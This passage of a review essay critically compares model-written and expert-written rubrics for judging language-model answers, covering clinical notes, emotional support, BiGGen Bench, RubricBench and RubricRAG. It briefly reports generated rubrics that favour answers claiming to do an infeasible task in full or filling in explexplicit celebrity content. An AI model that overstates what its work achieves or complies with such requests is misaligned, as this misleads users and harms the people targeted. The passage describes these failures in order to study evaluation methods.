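The researchers never put o3's rubrics through the acceptance test. In one way this makes the result more impressive, since unfiltered rubrics did about as well as filtered ones. But a median over 823 cases can look good even when many of the rubrics are bad. Nearly half of the clinicians' drafts failed the test, and the share of o3's that would have failed is unknown. The clinicians have already picked a best and a worst note for every case, so testing o3's rubrics would take only the scoring itself: fewer than 10,000 scorings, or roughly $300 at the study's average of about 3 cents each.

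Rubrics can produce similar rankings without having similar content, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the agreement came from the study's design, because every rubric had to cover completeness and repetition (two of the five criteria in a typical clinician's rubric) and the same LLM judge applied them all. If a model filled in the starter rubrics, some of the clinicians' criteria may also have come from a model. Hwang and colleagues found that a benchmark's overall scores matched experts' preferences almost as often as the experts matched each other (52 percent against 55 percent), but its scores for individual qualities, such as relevance, matched them less well. Agreement on the overall order is therefore weak evidence that the individual criteria are right.

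The study also had too few clinicians per case for the statistical tests designed to judge whether a model can replace human annotators. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) argue that an agreement figure alone can't justify replacing people, because there is no cutoff for how much agreement is enough. Their test leaves out one human annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the others as well as that person did. It needs at least three annotators, all labelling the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people label everything, but still needs three human labels per item. It replaces one of them with the model's label and checks that disagreement rises by no more than a set margin, 10 percent by default. The models passed in 35 percent of 201 combinations of model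 and dataset, or 47 percent with the best prompt for each.

Canvas had only two clinician rubrics per case. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items are often enough. If the scores from each rubric count as labels, adding a third clinician rubric for 100 cases might be enough. At $56 per rubric, those would cost about $5,600.

### What the clinicians found hard to write

The researchers sent the clinicians a 45-question survey afterwards. The median respondent reported spending 18 minutes per case, rated their confidence that the rubrics captured what a correct note should contain at 4 out of 5, and rated their trust in the method for testing a real clinical tool at 8 out of 10. Half said they got faster with practice, and the other half said their pace stayed the same. Long behavioural health conversations and oncology cases with complicated treatment took the most time.

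The clinicians had the most trouble writing criteria for treatment plans, patients' emotions and who had said what. For example, Hyperscribe sometimes recorded a clinician's personal anecdote as the patient's history. One clinician complained that rubrics "tended to be very generic", mostly for treatment plans. So even rubrics that experts write for a single case can miss the part that depends most on clinical judgment.

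o3's instructions avoided much of that difficulty. They limited its rubrics to documentation, meaning how accurately a note records what people said during the visit, with relevant context from the chart. Most of what such a rubric needs is in the transcript. If the doctor raises a dose, a model can write "Reward for recording the new dose" without knowing whether the new dose is safe. In the acetaminophen example, by contrast, the writer of the rubric has to supply the medical knowledge. Documentation is therefore one of the easier places for a model to replace an expert. Only 4 percent of the cases were of high acuity, so the study also says little about emergencies.

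### A company testing its own product

Canvas Medical built Hyperscribe, paid the clinicians, and employed or contracted the researchers who designed and ran the study. Five of the clinicians who wrote rubrics also helped write the paper. When Canvas launched the product, it complained in *The Age Old Battle of Healthcare* of "a lot of gaming" in AI benchmarks and promised to publish its evaluation code and benchmark data. The researchers have since prepared the cases and rubrics for public release, so outsiders should be able to repeat the comparison.

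The rise in scores from 84 to 95 percent probably reflects a real improvement, since complaints from users in live practice also fell. Errors made up 79 percent of feedback in September 2025 and 30 percent in December, although there were only 107 comments. But a score of 95 percent doesn't mean that the notes are nearly as good as a clinician's, because the people who wrote the rubrics had compared Hyperscribe's notes only with one another. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a separate study in which AI notes were consistently worse than human ones, particularly in thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. That study used 11 AI scribes, 18 human note takers and 30 raters who didn't know who or what had written each note, according to HealthDay, but it covered only five cases.

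### Who writes and who scores

Shah and colleagues describe four ways to divide the work between clinicians and models. If clinicians both write the rubrics and score the notes, validity should be highest, but repeated testing becomes too expensive. In the study's main arrangement, clinicians write the rubrics and a model scores the notes, so experts still decide what counts as correct and each new version is cheap to test. If a model does both, rubrics cost almost nothing. The researchers dismiss the fourth option, in which a model writes and clinicians score, because it uses experts' time on the less valuable task.

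The study tested only the two arrangements in which a model did the scoring. No clinician scored notes against a rubric, so the study assumes that human scoring is more valid. Having clinicians score notes with a generated rubric, an option the researchers dismiss, could also be useful on a small scale, since a clinician who scores even a few notes is likely to notice vague criteria and perhaps missing ones.

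Shah and colleagues recommend using generated rubrics for routine testing, with enough clinician rubrics to check them against. They don't specify the proportions. If clinicians covered only a tenth of the cases, the cost of their rubrics would fall from $91,900 to about $9,200 at the same price per rubric. But the comparison would become less informative as Hyperscribe improved. At least a quarter of scores are already at 100 percent, so clinicians would need to keep writing stricter criteria or finding harder cases, at $56 or more per rubric.

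## Experiments with principles written by psychologists and by models

Guidance on comforting a person in distress is harder to derive from the case itself than a rubric for a clinical note, because the person's message describes the problem but not how to help. Hongli Zhan of the University of Texas at Austin led two studies of such guidance. RESORT (2024) tested whether principles written by psychologists improve a model's replies, and SPRI (2025) had models write the principles themselves.

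### Six constitutions for emotional support

Cognitive reappraisal means changing how one feels about a situation by changing how one interprets it. It rests on the theory that emotions come from people's judgments about events, which psychologists call appraisals. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (Zhan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people after a breakup. Andy thinks it was his fault and feels guilty, while Betty thinks her partner treated her unfairly and feels angry. A helpful friend might go beyond sympathy, which would not change either appraisal, by reminding Andy that a relationship takes effort from both partners and suggesting to Betty that this is a chance to reflect.

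RESORT, short for "reappraisals for emotional support", covers six of the 47 kinds of appraisal that an earlier review had identified, such as whether people feel responsible for a situation and whether they think they can control it. Psychologists wrote a constitution of two to seven sentences for each of the six. Under the one on responsibility, the model should reassure people who worry about things they didn't cause, but encourage people who have behaved badly to consider their own part. The constitutions aren't specific to a person, so the same six can be used for any number of messages.

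The researchers collected 400 posts from Reddit forums on anxiety, anger, parenting and COVID-19. GPT-4 turbo, Llama 2 (13B) and Mistral (7B) wrote replies under several conditions. In one, the researchers only asked the model to "help the narrator of the text reappraise the situation". In another, they added one constitution to the prompt. In an iterative version, the model wrote a reply using one constitution and then revised it with each of the other five in turn.

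Four psychologists with master's or doctoral degrees rated 184 of these replies to 22 posts, including 41 replies written by people. Two psychologists rated each reply for alignment with the constitution (1 to 10), empathy (1 to 5), harmfulness and factual accuracy.

| Model | Alignment, plain prompt | Alignment, one constitution | Empathy, plain prompt | Empathy, one constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
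| GPT-4 turbo | 3.88 | 7.31 | 3.31 | 3.81 |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 6.25 | 7.81 | 3.88 | 3.75 |
| Mistral (7B) | 4.36 | 6.50 | 2.86 | 3.43 |

Alignment scores rose by 1.6 to 3.4 points. But the score measures whether a reply follows a constitution that only the guided model had read, so any model that follows instructions should improve. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the score also tests instruction-following. Empathy, a more independent measure, improved less. One constitution raised empathy in two of the three models, and the iterative version raised it in all three. The samples were also very small, with 184 replies spread over three models and eight conditions, so each average in the table is based on seven or eight replies.

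The human replies, including an expert's, were rated lower than those of models given a few paragraphs of expert guidance in their prompts. The expert, a doctoral student in psychology who was also a coauthor, wrote twenty replies that averaged 5.79 for alignment. The most popular Reddit comments averaged 2.75, and the psychologists marked 39 percent of them as harmful, compared with about 2 percent of the models' replies.

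The psychologists agreed with each other only moderately, even after training for the task. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.45 for alignment and 0.40 for empathy. When the researchers used GPT-4 as a judge, its agreement with the psychologists was lower, at 0.21 for alignment and 0.31 for empathy.

GPT-4 also gave higher scores, averaging 7.50 for alignment on the student's 20 replies, compared with 5.79 from the psychologists. Its scores differed less between good and bad guidance. Adding a constitution raised Mistral's alignment score by 2.14 points when the psychologists graded the replies but by only 0.76 when GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 graded replies to all 400 posts and the psychologists graded only a sample. These differences matter for SPRI because GPT-4 was the only grader of its replies.

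### How SPRI writes principles for one query

SPRI, short for "Situated-Principles", uses two models. A base model writes principles for the query and then an answer that follows them. A critic model comments on each draft and scores it from 1 to 5. Zhan and colleagues used Prometheus-2-8x7B, an open model built for evaluating text, as the critic in every experiment. The critic doesn't have to be larger or more capable than the base model.

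In the first stage, the base model M reads the query T and any seed examples S, which are pairs of a query and a human-written principle or rubric. It writes a first set of principles:

K₀ = M(T, S)

The critic reads the query and the principles and returns feedback F₀, including a score. If the score is 4 or 5, the principles are final. Otherwise the base model revises them:

K₁ = M(T, K₀, F₀)

This continues for up to four rounds. If no version has scored at least 4 by then, SPRI uses the last one. The second stage works the same way, except that the base model drafts an answer and the critic scores it on how well it follows the final principles.

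Each query takes at least four model calls: to write the principles, score them, write the answer and score it. A stage that uses all four rounds takes nine calls, so the maximum for both stages is 18. In the emotional-support experiment, queries averaged 4.3 to 6.0 calls, depending on the base model. If these figures include the critic's calls, as they presumably do, the critic usually accepted the first draft. Much of SPRI's effect may therefore come from making the model write principles before it answers, rather than from the revisions. The researchers varied the seed examples but never removed the critic, so its contribution is unknown.

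The critic's instructions may also have discouraged specific principles. In the version for general questions, principles get a 4 only if they provide a good framework for "similar questions", and a 5 only if they apply to a wide range of them. A principle that fits only one person's situation could therefore score lower.

One published example starts with a post by a British student taking A levels, the exams that decide university places. The student needs straight A's and has five exams left, three of them over the next three days. The post describes pulling out hair in the shower, brain fog, nausea, a jaw so tense that the student feared a heart attack, and so little appetite that one pair of trousers falls down. The goal was to change how responsible the student felt for the situation.

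GPT-4o-mini wrote principles that exam pressure is common and not the student's responsibility alone, and that self-worth should not depend on grades. The principles also included suggesting mindfulness or physical activity if the student was "engaging in unhealthy coping mechanisms". The final reply followed them closely. It told the student that their worth isn't tied to their grades, suggested mindfulness or gentle activity, and advised taking each exam as it comes.

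These principles suit a post about an exam better than the psychologists' constitution, which never mentions exams. But they omit the weight loss and most of the physical symptoms, which a clinician might well have wanted the reply to address. The reply also drops the "if" and tells the student to stop "resorting to unhealthy coping mechanisms", although the post is mostly about symptoms. The critic scored the reply only on how well it followed the principles, so the score was unlikely to reflect anything they left out.

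### Replies to 30 Reddit posts

The first experiment used 30 posts from the RESORT data. Four base models replied to the posts under three conditions: with a plain prompt, with SPRI, and with the psychologists' constitutions. GPT-4 scored the replies. SPRI used one of the six constitutions as a seed example.

| Base model | Plain prompt | SPRI | Six constitutions in turn | One constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
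| GPT-4o-mini | 7.90 | 8.00 | 8.67 | 8.90 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 7.77 | 8.17 | 8.53 | 8.80 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 7.10 | 7.90 | 8.33 | 8.47 |
| Mixtral (8x7B) | 7.53 | 8.03 | 8.17 | 8.57 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 8.03 | 8.43 | 8.69 |

All scores are for alignment, out of 10. Zhan and colleagues conclude that SPRI performs "on-par" with the psychologists' principles, but on average it closed about 53 percent of the gap between the plain prompt and the six constitutions. For GPT-4o-mini, it closed 13 percent, and the improvement over the plain prompt was not statistically significant. The researchers ran statistical tests comparing SPRI's scores with those of the simpler prompts, but not with those of the expert principles.

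The comparison also depends on how the model uses the constitutions. The paper's main results use the iterative version, which the researchers describe as the better of the two, but a single constitution scored higher on alignment with every model. Measured against the single constitution, SPRI closed about 41 percent of the gap and needed four to six model calls instead of one.

Replies guided by the psychologists' principles followed those principles more closely, but GPT-4 rated SPRI's replies higher for empathy, at an average of 4.69 out of 5, compared with 4.34 for the six constitutions and 4.33 for the plain prompt. Expert guidance lowered the empathy scores of Mixtral and Llama 3.1, perhaps because repeated revision toward six different goals made the replies less personal. SPRI's replies were also more factually consistent with the posts on average.

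It is uncertain how a psychologist would rate them. The SPRI paper justifies using GPT-4 by citing a "strong correlation" with psychologists' ratings in RESORT, but RESORT describes the agreement as moderate. If GPT-4 again understated the benefit of expert guidance, as it seems to have done for Mistral, the true gap between SPRI and the constitutions could be wider than 0.4 points, but SPRI's lead over the plain prompt could be wider too.

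A new round of expert ratings would not be very expensive. Thirty posts, four models and three conditions give 360 replies, or 720 ratings if two psychologists rated each one. At five minutes per rating, that is 60 hours of work, which would cost $1,200 at RESORT's minimum rate of $20 an hour and $6,000 at $100 an hour.

Even if model-written principles matched the psychologists' on this task, they would save little expert work. Psychologists had to write only six short texts to cover every post, and SPRI still used one of them. Automation could save much more work on instance-specific rubrics.

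### Rubrics for 695 test questions

*The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of that. Its 765 questions are designed to measure nine abilities of language models. Each question comes with a reference answer and a rubric describing what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. Human raters have scored four models' answers to most of the questions.

GPT-4 drafted about half of the rubrics that the SPRI paper treats as human work. Eighteen coauthors, with native speakers of ten languages for the multilingual part, wrote the 385 questions and rubrics that passed an initial review. GPT-4 then produced another 385, using the handwritten ones as examples. The coauthors checked the whole set, revised items that one reviewer had flagged, and removed five that two reviewers had rejected. Most of these people were AI researchers, so "expert rubric" is a loose description,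 particularly for the questions on legal reasoning.

Zhan and colleagues used the benchmark's 695 non-multilingual questions, with 2,780 answers. Four LLM judges scored the answers under different rubrics. The researchers compared each judge's scores with the human scores using Pearson's correlation, which is 1 for a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 for no linear relationship. SPRI's seed examples were three of the benchmark's rubrics for each of the eight abilities.

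| Rubric | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 (70B) | Mixtral (8x7B) | Prometheus 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a score from 1 to 5 | 0.377 | 0.386 | 0.307 | 0.311 | 0.345 |
| MT-Bench rubric | 0.416 | 0.421 | 0.273 | 0.289 | 0.350 |
| SPRI without seeds | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.341 |
| SPRI with three seeds | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.288 | 0.333 | 0.393 |
| Benchmark's own rubrics | 0.550 | 0.556 | 0.367 | 0.386 | 0.465 |

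The MT-Bench rubric is a generic list of qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. SPRI's lead over this rubric was only 0.04, which closed about 38 percent of the gap between the generic rubric and the benchmark's own rubrics. The researchers call the remaining difference of 0.07 "relatively small", but it is larger than SPRI's lead. With Mixtral, SPRI did worse than the plain request for a score.

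The researchers withheld the reference answers from these judges because they had found that a judge often relied on the reference and overlooked the rubric. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of the rubrics but a less realistic one, since a standard BiGGen Bench prompt, such as the one in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), includes the reference answer. Lee (2025), a coauthor of the benchmark at LG AI Research, gives a correlation of 0.623 for GPT-4 Turbo. In ordinary use, a good reference answer might make up for some weaknesses of a generated rubric.

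The averages combine abilities with very different results. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the correlation on safety questions was 0.66 for the benchmark's rubrics, 0.39 for SPRI and 0.11 for the plain request. SPRI did better than the benchmark's rubrics on questions about what other people think and feel, at 0.50 against 0.38. With Llama 3.1 as the judge, the gap on safety was similar, but SPRI did not have the advantage on questions about other people's thoughts and feelings. *RubricBench* (2026) also found that safety was the area most sensitive to rubric quality.

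One of the published examples suggests why a generated rubric may fall short. The task is to translate "Je voudrais un expresso, s'il vous plaît" into English, but the worked examples above it translate French into German. This tests whether a model follows the instruction or the pattern, so the benchmark's rubric gives 5 for an accurate English translation and 1 for an accurate German one. GPT-4o-mini's rubric, produced with SPRI, would be reasonable for an ordinary translation exercise, but it assesses only whether the English translation is accurate and grammatical. It reserves 1 for a translation that "does not convey the original meaning at all", which isn't true of a correct German sentence, so a judge could easily give the wrong answer a middling score.

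Llama 3.1 appears to do much better on a question that asks for a simple explanation of blockchain. Its rubric closely resembles the benchmark's, but the resemblance may be misleading. Both rubrics call the answer a "revision", although the question does not ask for one, so the wording may have come from a seed example. The 695 questions are all the non-multilingual ones in the benchmark, so unless the researchers removed the 24 seeds before scoring, about 3 percent of the test questions had their own rubric in the prompt. That is too few to explain the whole improvement, but rubrics for similar questions may also have supplied phrases that a judge could use.

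Researchers still use BiGGen Bench in work on generated rubrics. *RARE* (2026), for instance, uses it to evaluate a method in which rubrics change during training.

### What the seed examples contribute

SPRI's average advantage over the generic, human-written MT-Bench rubric depends entirely on its seeds, the three examples supplied for each ability. Without them, SPRI's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.341, slightly below both the MT-Bench rubric and the plain request for a score. Much of this shortfall came from Mixtral. With the two strongest judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1, the unseeded rubrics still beat the plain request but not the MT-Bench rubric.

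The same was largely true of the emotional-support task. Without a seed constitution to imitate, SPRI's average alignment fell from 8.03 to 7.69. At 7.69, it closed only 14 percent of the gap between the plain prompt and the six constitutions. The drop removed about three-quarters of SPRI's improvement over the plain prompt, which scored 7.58. Zhan and colleagues describe it as a drop of about 4 percent and take it as evidence that SPRI is robust. The seed may have helped partly by showing the model what the graders would look for, since alignment measured how well a reply followed constitutions of that kind. Empathy hardly depended on the seed, averaging 4.61 without one, still well above the plain prompt's 4.33.

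The researchers also tried six general-purpose seeds, on subjects such as sex education and how to greet a client from Saudi Arabia. These worked about as well as no seeds, which shows that the useful part of a seed is its content, not its format. When a model used one of the six as its guidance instead of writing its own principles, the results were much worse. Average alignment fell to 4.37, and the rubric correlation to 0.20. Irrelevant guidance can therefore be worse than none, which supports SPRI's premise that principles should fit the query.

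*RubricRAG* supports the same conclusion. Showing a model a few fixed examples made its rubrics only modestly more similar to human ones. Retrieving human rubrics for similar queries helped more, perhaps because the model borrows criteria as well as format. The approach works best where experts have already written many rubrics, so it extends their work to more queries but still depends on it.

### Answers for fine-tuning

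The third experiment used SPRI to produce training data. Llama 3 (70B) wrote principles and answers for 10,000 questions from the public dataset Dolly and 50,000 from another, MixInstruct. The researchers then fine-tuned six smaller models on the answers. Three were base models, trained only to predict text, and three had already been trained further to follow instructions. The researchers tested the fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

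SPRI's data gave better scores than every other source of answers for all six models and both datasets. Its average was 56.5 percent, compared with 53.9 percent for both Self-Align's general principles and a method in which the model simply criticised and revised its answers. Answers Llama wrote without principles gave 52.8 percent.

For the three base models, SPRI's data raised the average from 44.3 to 55.3 percent. Unguided answers from a stronger Llama model raised it to 51.6, so about two-thirds of the 11-point gain came from using that model as a teacher, and the rest came from SPRI. The results were mixed for models that could already follow instructions. Llama 3.1 (8B) improved by about 2 points, and Gemma 2 gained with one dataset and lost slightly with the other. Mistral fell from 66.1 percent to 56.4 with Dolly and 58.0 with MixInstruct, so the new data undid some of its earlier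 training. SPRI made little difference on five other benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

No expert wrote principles for these questions, so the experiment doesn't show whether SPRI can match one. It also shows that seeds can bring unrelated concerns into answers, as Constitutional AI's randomly drawn principles did. SPRI used the six general-purpose seeds here, several of which concern discrimination or cultural differences. Asked how to make pho spicier, the model wrote a principle about "cultural sensitivity towards traditional Vietnamese cuisine". Asked whether a body weakens without exercise, it wrote one about avoiding ableist and ageist stereotypes, and more than half of the answer was about barriers to exercise.

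### Learning which principles work

SPRI accepts a principle if the critic approves it. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, applies a stricter test, checking whether the principle leads to the right judgment. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a reward model that reads a query and one or more answers, writes principles for judging them, comments on each answer and scores it from 1 to 10.

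The first experiment tested whether a model's own principles help it judge. GPT-4o chose the better of two chat answers 76.1 percent of the time without principles and 75.9 percent with principles it wrote itself. With only the principles that had led to correct judgments, its accuracy rose to 77.8 percent. Gemma 2 (27B) gained more, going from 59.1 percent to 64.0 percent with its own principles and 68.0 percent with the filtered ones. On a second test, about following instructions, unfiltered principles helped neither model. The filter relied on the correct answers, so it could not be used on new queries. But the results show that a model can write useful principles without being able to tell which ones are useful.

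DeepSeek's method, self-principled critique tuning, trains a model to write useful principles more often. In the first stage, the model judges sets of answers in which the best one is already known. The researchers discard its incorrect judgments, along with questions it always gets right, and fine-tune it on the rest. In the second stage, reinforcement learning gives the model a reward of 1 when it scores the best answer highest and −1 when it doesn't. Nobody rates the principles themselves, so they improve only because better principles lead to better judgments.

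The resulting 27-billion-parameter model averaged 69.9 percent on a set of benchmarks for reward models, compared with 67.5 percent for a version that did not write principles. This 2.4-point benefit is small, but it is clearer than in SPRI, where the effect of the principles is hard to separate from that of the seeds.

Writing new principles each time also allows the model to vote. It can judge the same answers k times, with a different set of principles each time, and add up the scores. If Sᵢⱼ is the score of answer i under the j-th set, the total is

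Sᵢ = Sᵢ₁ + Sᵢ₂ + … + Sᵢₖ

Suppose one answer scores 7, 5 and 9 under three sets of principles, and another scores 6, 8 and 6. The first answer wins by 21 to 20, even though the second set strongly favoured the other answer. With 32 sets, the average accuracy rose to 71.0 percent. It reached 72.8 percent when another model first discarded the least reliable judgments, compared with 71.3 percent for GPT-4o. An expert panel benefits similarly from different perspectives, although 32 samples from one model are likely to share its blind spots.

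Those blind spots may explain a weaker result on questions with a checkable answer, since writing down what a correct answer needs is little help if the model doesn't know what that is. The model was right 59.8 percent of the time, or 63.2 percent with voting and filtering. A conventional reward model, which gives a score without explanation, reached 66.7 percent after comparable training.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) starts from a single query and improves its rubric using comparisons between synthetic answers, which could reduce the need for seed examples. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) instead trains models to follow principles that came from users' values, not from specialists. The 125 principles used for training are general preferences, such as giving friendly responses.

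In *Evolution without Large Models* (2025), three people spent four hours writing principles for 1,000 training examples, and a model wrote its own set. Two small models trained with each set did about equally well, with the model's principles ahead on six of eight scores. But the comparison was with people working quickly. Even if each person worked for the full four hours, they had an average of only 43 seconds per example, while the physicians who wrote ClinConsensus had hours for each case.

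DeepSeek's approach doesn't require such writing, but it still requires data on which answers are better. Liu and colleagues could use existing preference datasets because they were training a judge for general use. For questions about drug doses or a suicidal patient, an expert would have to supply the preferences. Comparing two answers is usually quicker than writing a rubric, so experts might do less work per query, but they would teach the model through their choices without stating their reasons.

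## Comparisons of generated rubrics with expert ones

In the SPRI experiment, an LLM judge performed slightly better with generated rubrics than with a generic one, but worse than with the benchmark's own. Several newer studies compare generated and human rubrics more directly, and their results seem to conflict. In one, a model's own rubrics were hardly better than none. In another, generated rubrics ranked 22 models almost exactly as doctors' rubrics did. In a small test on research questions, experts preferred an automated rubric to a human one.

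Much of the conflict between these comparisons comes from differences in method. A researcher can have the same judge use each rubric and see which leads to more correct verdicts, or compare the rubrics' wording and scores. In the newest method, the researcher edits an answer to satisfy one rubric and checks whether its score on the other changes too.

### One judge, two rubrics

*RubricBench*, published in March 2026, contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing datasets. People had already marked the better answer in each pair. The pairs cover chat, coding, science and mathematics, instruction-following and safety. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote rubrics without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged them, keeping only the criteria they agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

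An LLM judge then judged which answer in each pair was better with no rubric, with a rubric it had written, and with the human rubric. Only the rubric changed, so any difference in accuracy should come from it.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Human rubric's lead over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
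| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

For six of the seven judges, writing their own rubric produced only 6 to 20 percent of the improvement that the human rubric did. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 41 percent, mainly because it did so badly without a rubric.

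Two people with experience in evaluating language models also judged 100 of the pairs. They were right 92 percent of the time with the human rubrics and 61 percent with rubrics from Gemini. When Gemini judged the same pairs, it was right 83 percent of the time with the human rubrics and 54 percent with the generated ones. So a better judge can't make up for a poor rubric, at least if it follows the rubric faithfully.

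Using more computation to generate and refine rubrics didn't help either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0 percent with four generated rubrics per instruction to 46.8 percent with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at about 57 percent. Having the models refine their rubrics changed accuracy by a point or less. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4 percent with two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, and 85.3 percent with eight.

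One example shows what the generated rubrics lacked. A user asks for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to the format of another system, MongoDB, and handles "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric requires the answer to say that this isn't realistic and to list the cases its code covers. The generated rubric treats "all the cases" as a requirement, and also requires a particular software library and code structure that the user didn't mention. The human rubric favours an answer that says the task is infeasible and offers a limited version, whereas the generated rubric favours one that claims to handle everything but converts only some queries.

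Another user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" but gives no interest rate. Under the generated rubric, an answer that assumes 3 percent and calculates the result correctly scores higher than one that asks for the rate.

The gap was widest on safety, where judges were right on 89 to 95 percent of pairs with human rubrics but only 25 to 39 percent with generated ones. For a request for explicit content about a real celebrity, the generated rubric rewarded the requested detail, while the human rubric required a refusal. There were only about 80 safety pairs, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

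The prompt used to generate the table's self-written rubrics may partly explain their poor results on safety. It calls for a checklist to judge whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives", so a model that follows it will naturally turn a harmful request into a list of requirements for fulfilling it. The prompt doesn't instruct the model to consider whether the request is safe or even possible. Four other methods of writing rubrics did about as badly on safety, at 29 to 39 percent, so the wording of one prompt can't be the whole explanation. Still, it would be easy to test adding a sentence that tells the model to consider whether a good answer should refuse.

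### Pairs chosen to mislead

Random guessing would score 50 percent on RubricBench, but GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek V3.2 scored about 40 percent without a rubric, because the researchers had looked for pairs that would mislead a judge. They kept a pair if the instruction was complicated, if the worse answer looked better, or if judge models made at least two reasoning errors when evaluating it. A worse answer counted as looking better if it was at least one and a half times as long as the better one, had neater formatting, or sounded more confident.

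This selection probably exaggerates the gap. Models' mistakes helped determine which pairs were kept, and a model that misjudges a pair is likely to write a rubric that makes the same mistake. The selection didn't put the human rubrics at this disadvantage. On BiGGen Bench, which didn't select for misleading answers, the benchmark's rubrics beat SPRI's by only 0.07 in correlation.

But selection can't explain why the same judges got about 83 to 85 percent of the same pairs right with a human rubric (73 percent for GPT-4o-mini). The information needed to decide most of these cases fits into about five short criteria, and the models didn't come up with it. Judges also need a rubric most when the worse answer looks better. RubricBench is therefore good evidence that generated rubrics fail on hard pairs, but weak evidence of how often such pairs occur in ordinary use.

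The study also provides little evidence about specialists. The nine annotators were practitioners and doctoral candidates, mostly in computer science and related fields. They noticed impossible requests and missing interest rates, which takes care and common sense more than professional training. A model may need a specialist's help more or less on a question about drug doses than it needed the annotators' help on these questions.

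Finally, accuracy depends on how well the judge applies the rubric. Even with human rubrics, the best judges got about 15 percent of the pairs wrong. In one case, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code that the rubric required, then chose it anyway for its better explanation. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports a simpler mistake. A HealthBench criterion requires that a response ask the user no follow-up questions, but two judges passed a response that consisted entirely of them.

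### Comparing the wording

If experts have already written rubrics for some queries, a researcher can check how many of the experts' criteria a model reproduces. This comparison doesn't require answers to the queries, but somebody has to decide when two differently worded criteria mean the same thing.

RubricBench counts a generated criterion as matching a human one only if both would accept and reject essentially the same answers. Five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26 and 54 percent of the human criteria. Between 54 and 76 percent of the generated criteria matched no human one, and the researchers call these hallucinations.

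Calling the extra criteria hallucinations is too harsh. Three of the five methods produced 13 to 15 criteria per instruction, while most human rubrics had four to six. If a generated rubric contains all five human criteria and ten sensible additions, two-thirds of its criteria still count as hallucinations. The low recovery rate is more worrying, because extra criteria don't make up for missing ones.

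*RubricRAG* uses degrees of similarity instead. An LLM judge gives each pair of criteria a similarity score, which the researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. Precision P is the average, over the generated criteria, of each one's similarity to its closest human criterion. Recall R is the same average taken over the human criteria. The two combine into

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

For example, if the closest matches for two human criteria score 0.8 and 0.4, recall is 0.6. If the closest matches for three generated criteria score 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, precision is 0.5 and F₁ is about 0.55.

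Measured agreement between generated and expert rubrics depends heavily on what the judge is told to count as a match. Skalnes and colleagues compared generated and physician rubrics for the same HealthBench queries and got an F₁ of around 0.5 with RubricRAG's method. When they counted a match only if one criterion logically implied the other, F₁ fell to as little as 0.1. An F₁ of 0.5 is therefore useful only for comparing generators under the same matching rule.

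### Comparing the scores

The usual alternative is to have both rubrics score the same answers. *GenRubric* (2026) does this with eight answers per query. It ranks the answers under each rubric and calculates Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6(d₁² + … + dₙ²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of answers and dᵢ is the difference between answer i's two ranks. If two rubrics rank four answers identically except that they swap the top two, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

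RubricRAG calculates the correlation differently, using one physician-written answer to each of 300 HealthBench queries. It checks whether the answers that score well under the physicians' rubrics also score well under the generated ones. This measures agreement on which queries have good answers, but not whether the rubrics can be used to distinguish two answers to the same query, which a developer comparing models would need.

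RubricRAG generated rubrics with Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. For each new query, the method finds the 20 most similar queries that already have physician rubrics and puts their rubrics in the prompt. The researchers compared this method with several alternatives.

| How the model learned to write rubrics | Similarity in wording (F₁) | Correlation of scores | Average score of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
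| Instructions only | 0.521 | 0.426 | −0.035 |
| 20 random physician rubrics in the prompt | 0.548 | 0.466 | 0.397 |
| Fine-tuning on physician rubrics | 0.481 | 0.457 | 0.287 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.551 | 0.331 | 0.134 |
| 20 retrieved physician rubrics in the prompt | 0.567 | 0.545 | 0.408 |
| Physicians' own rubrics, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 0.366 |

Retrieval did best on both similarity and correlation, and reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no close counterpart from 56 to 41 percent. But its rubrics had more redundant criteria, such as one rewarding an answer for advising a transfer to hospital and another penalising it for not doing so.

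Similar wording doesn't guarantee similar scores. The rubrics in the reinforcement learning row were worded more like the physicians' than those in the rows for instructions only, random examples or fine-tuning, but their scores agreed least with the physicians'.

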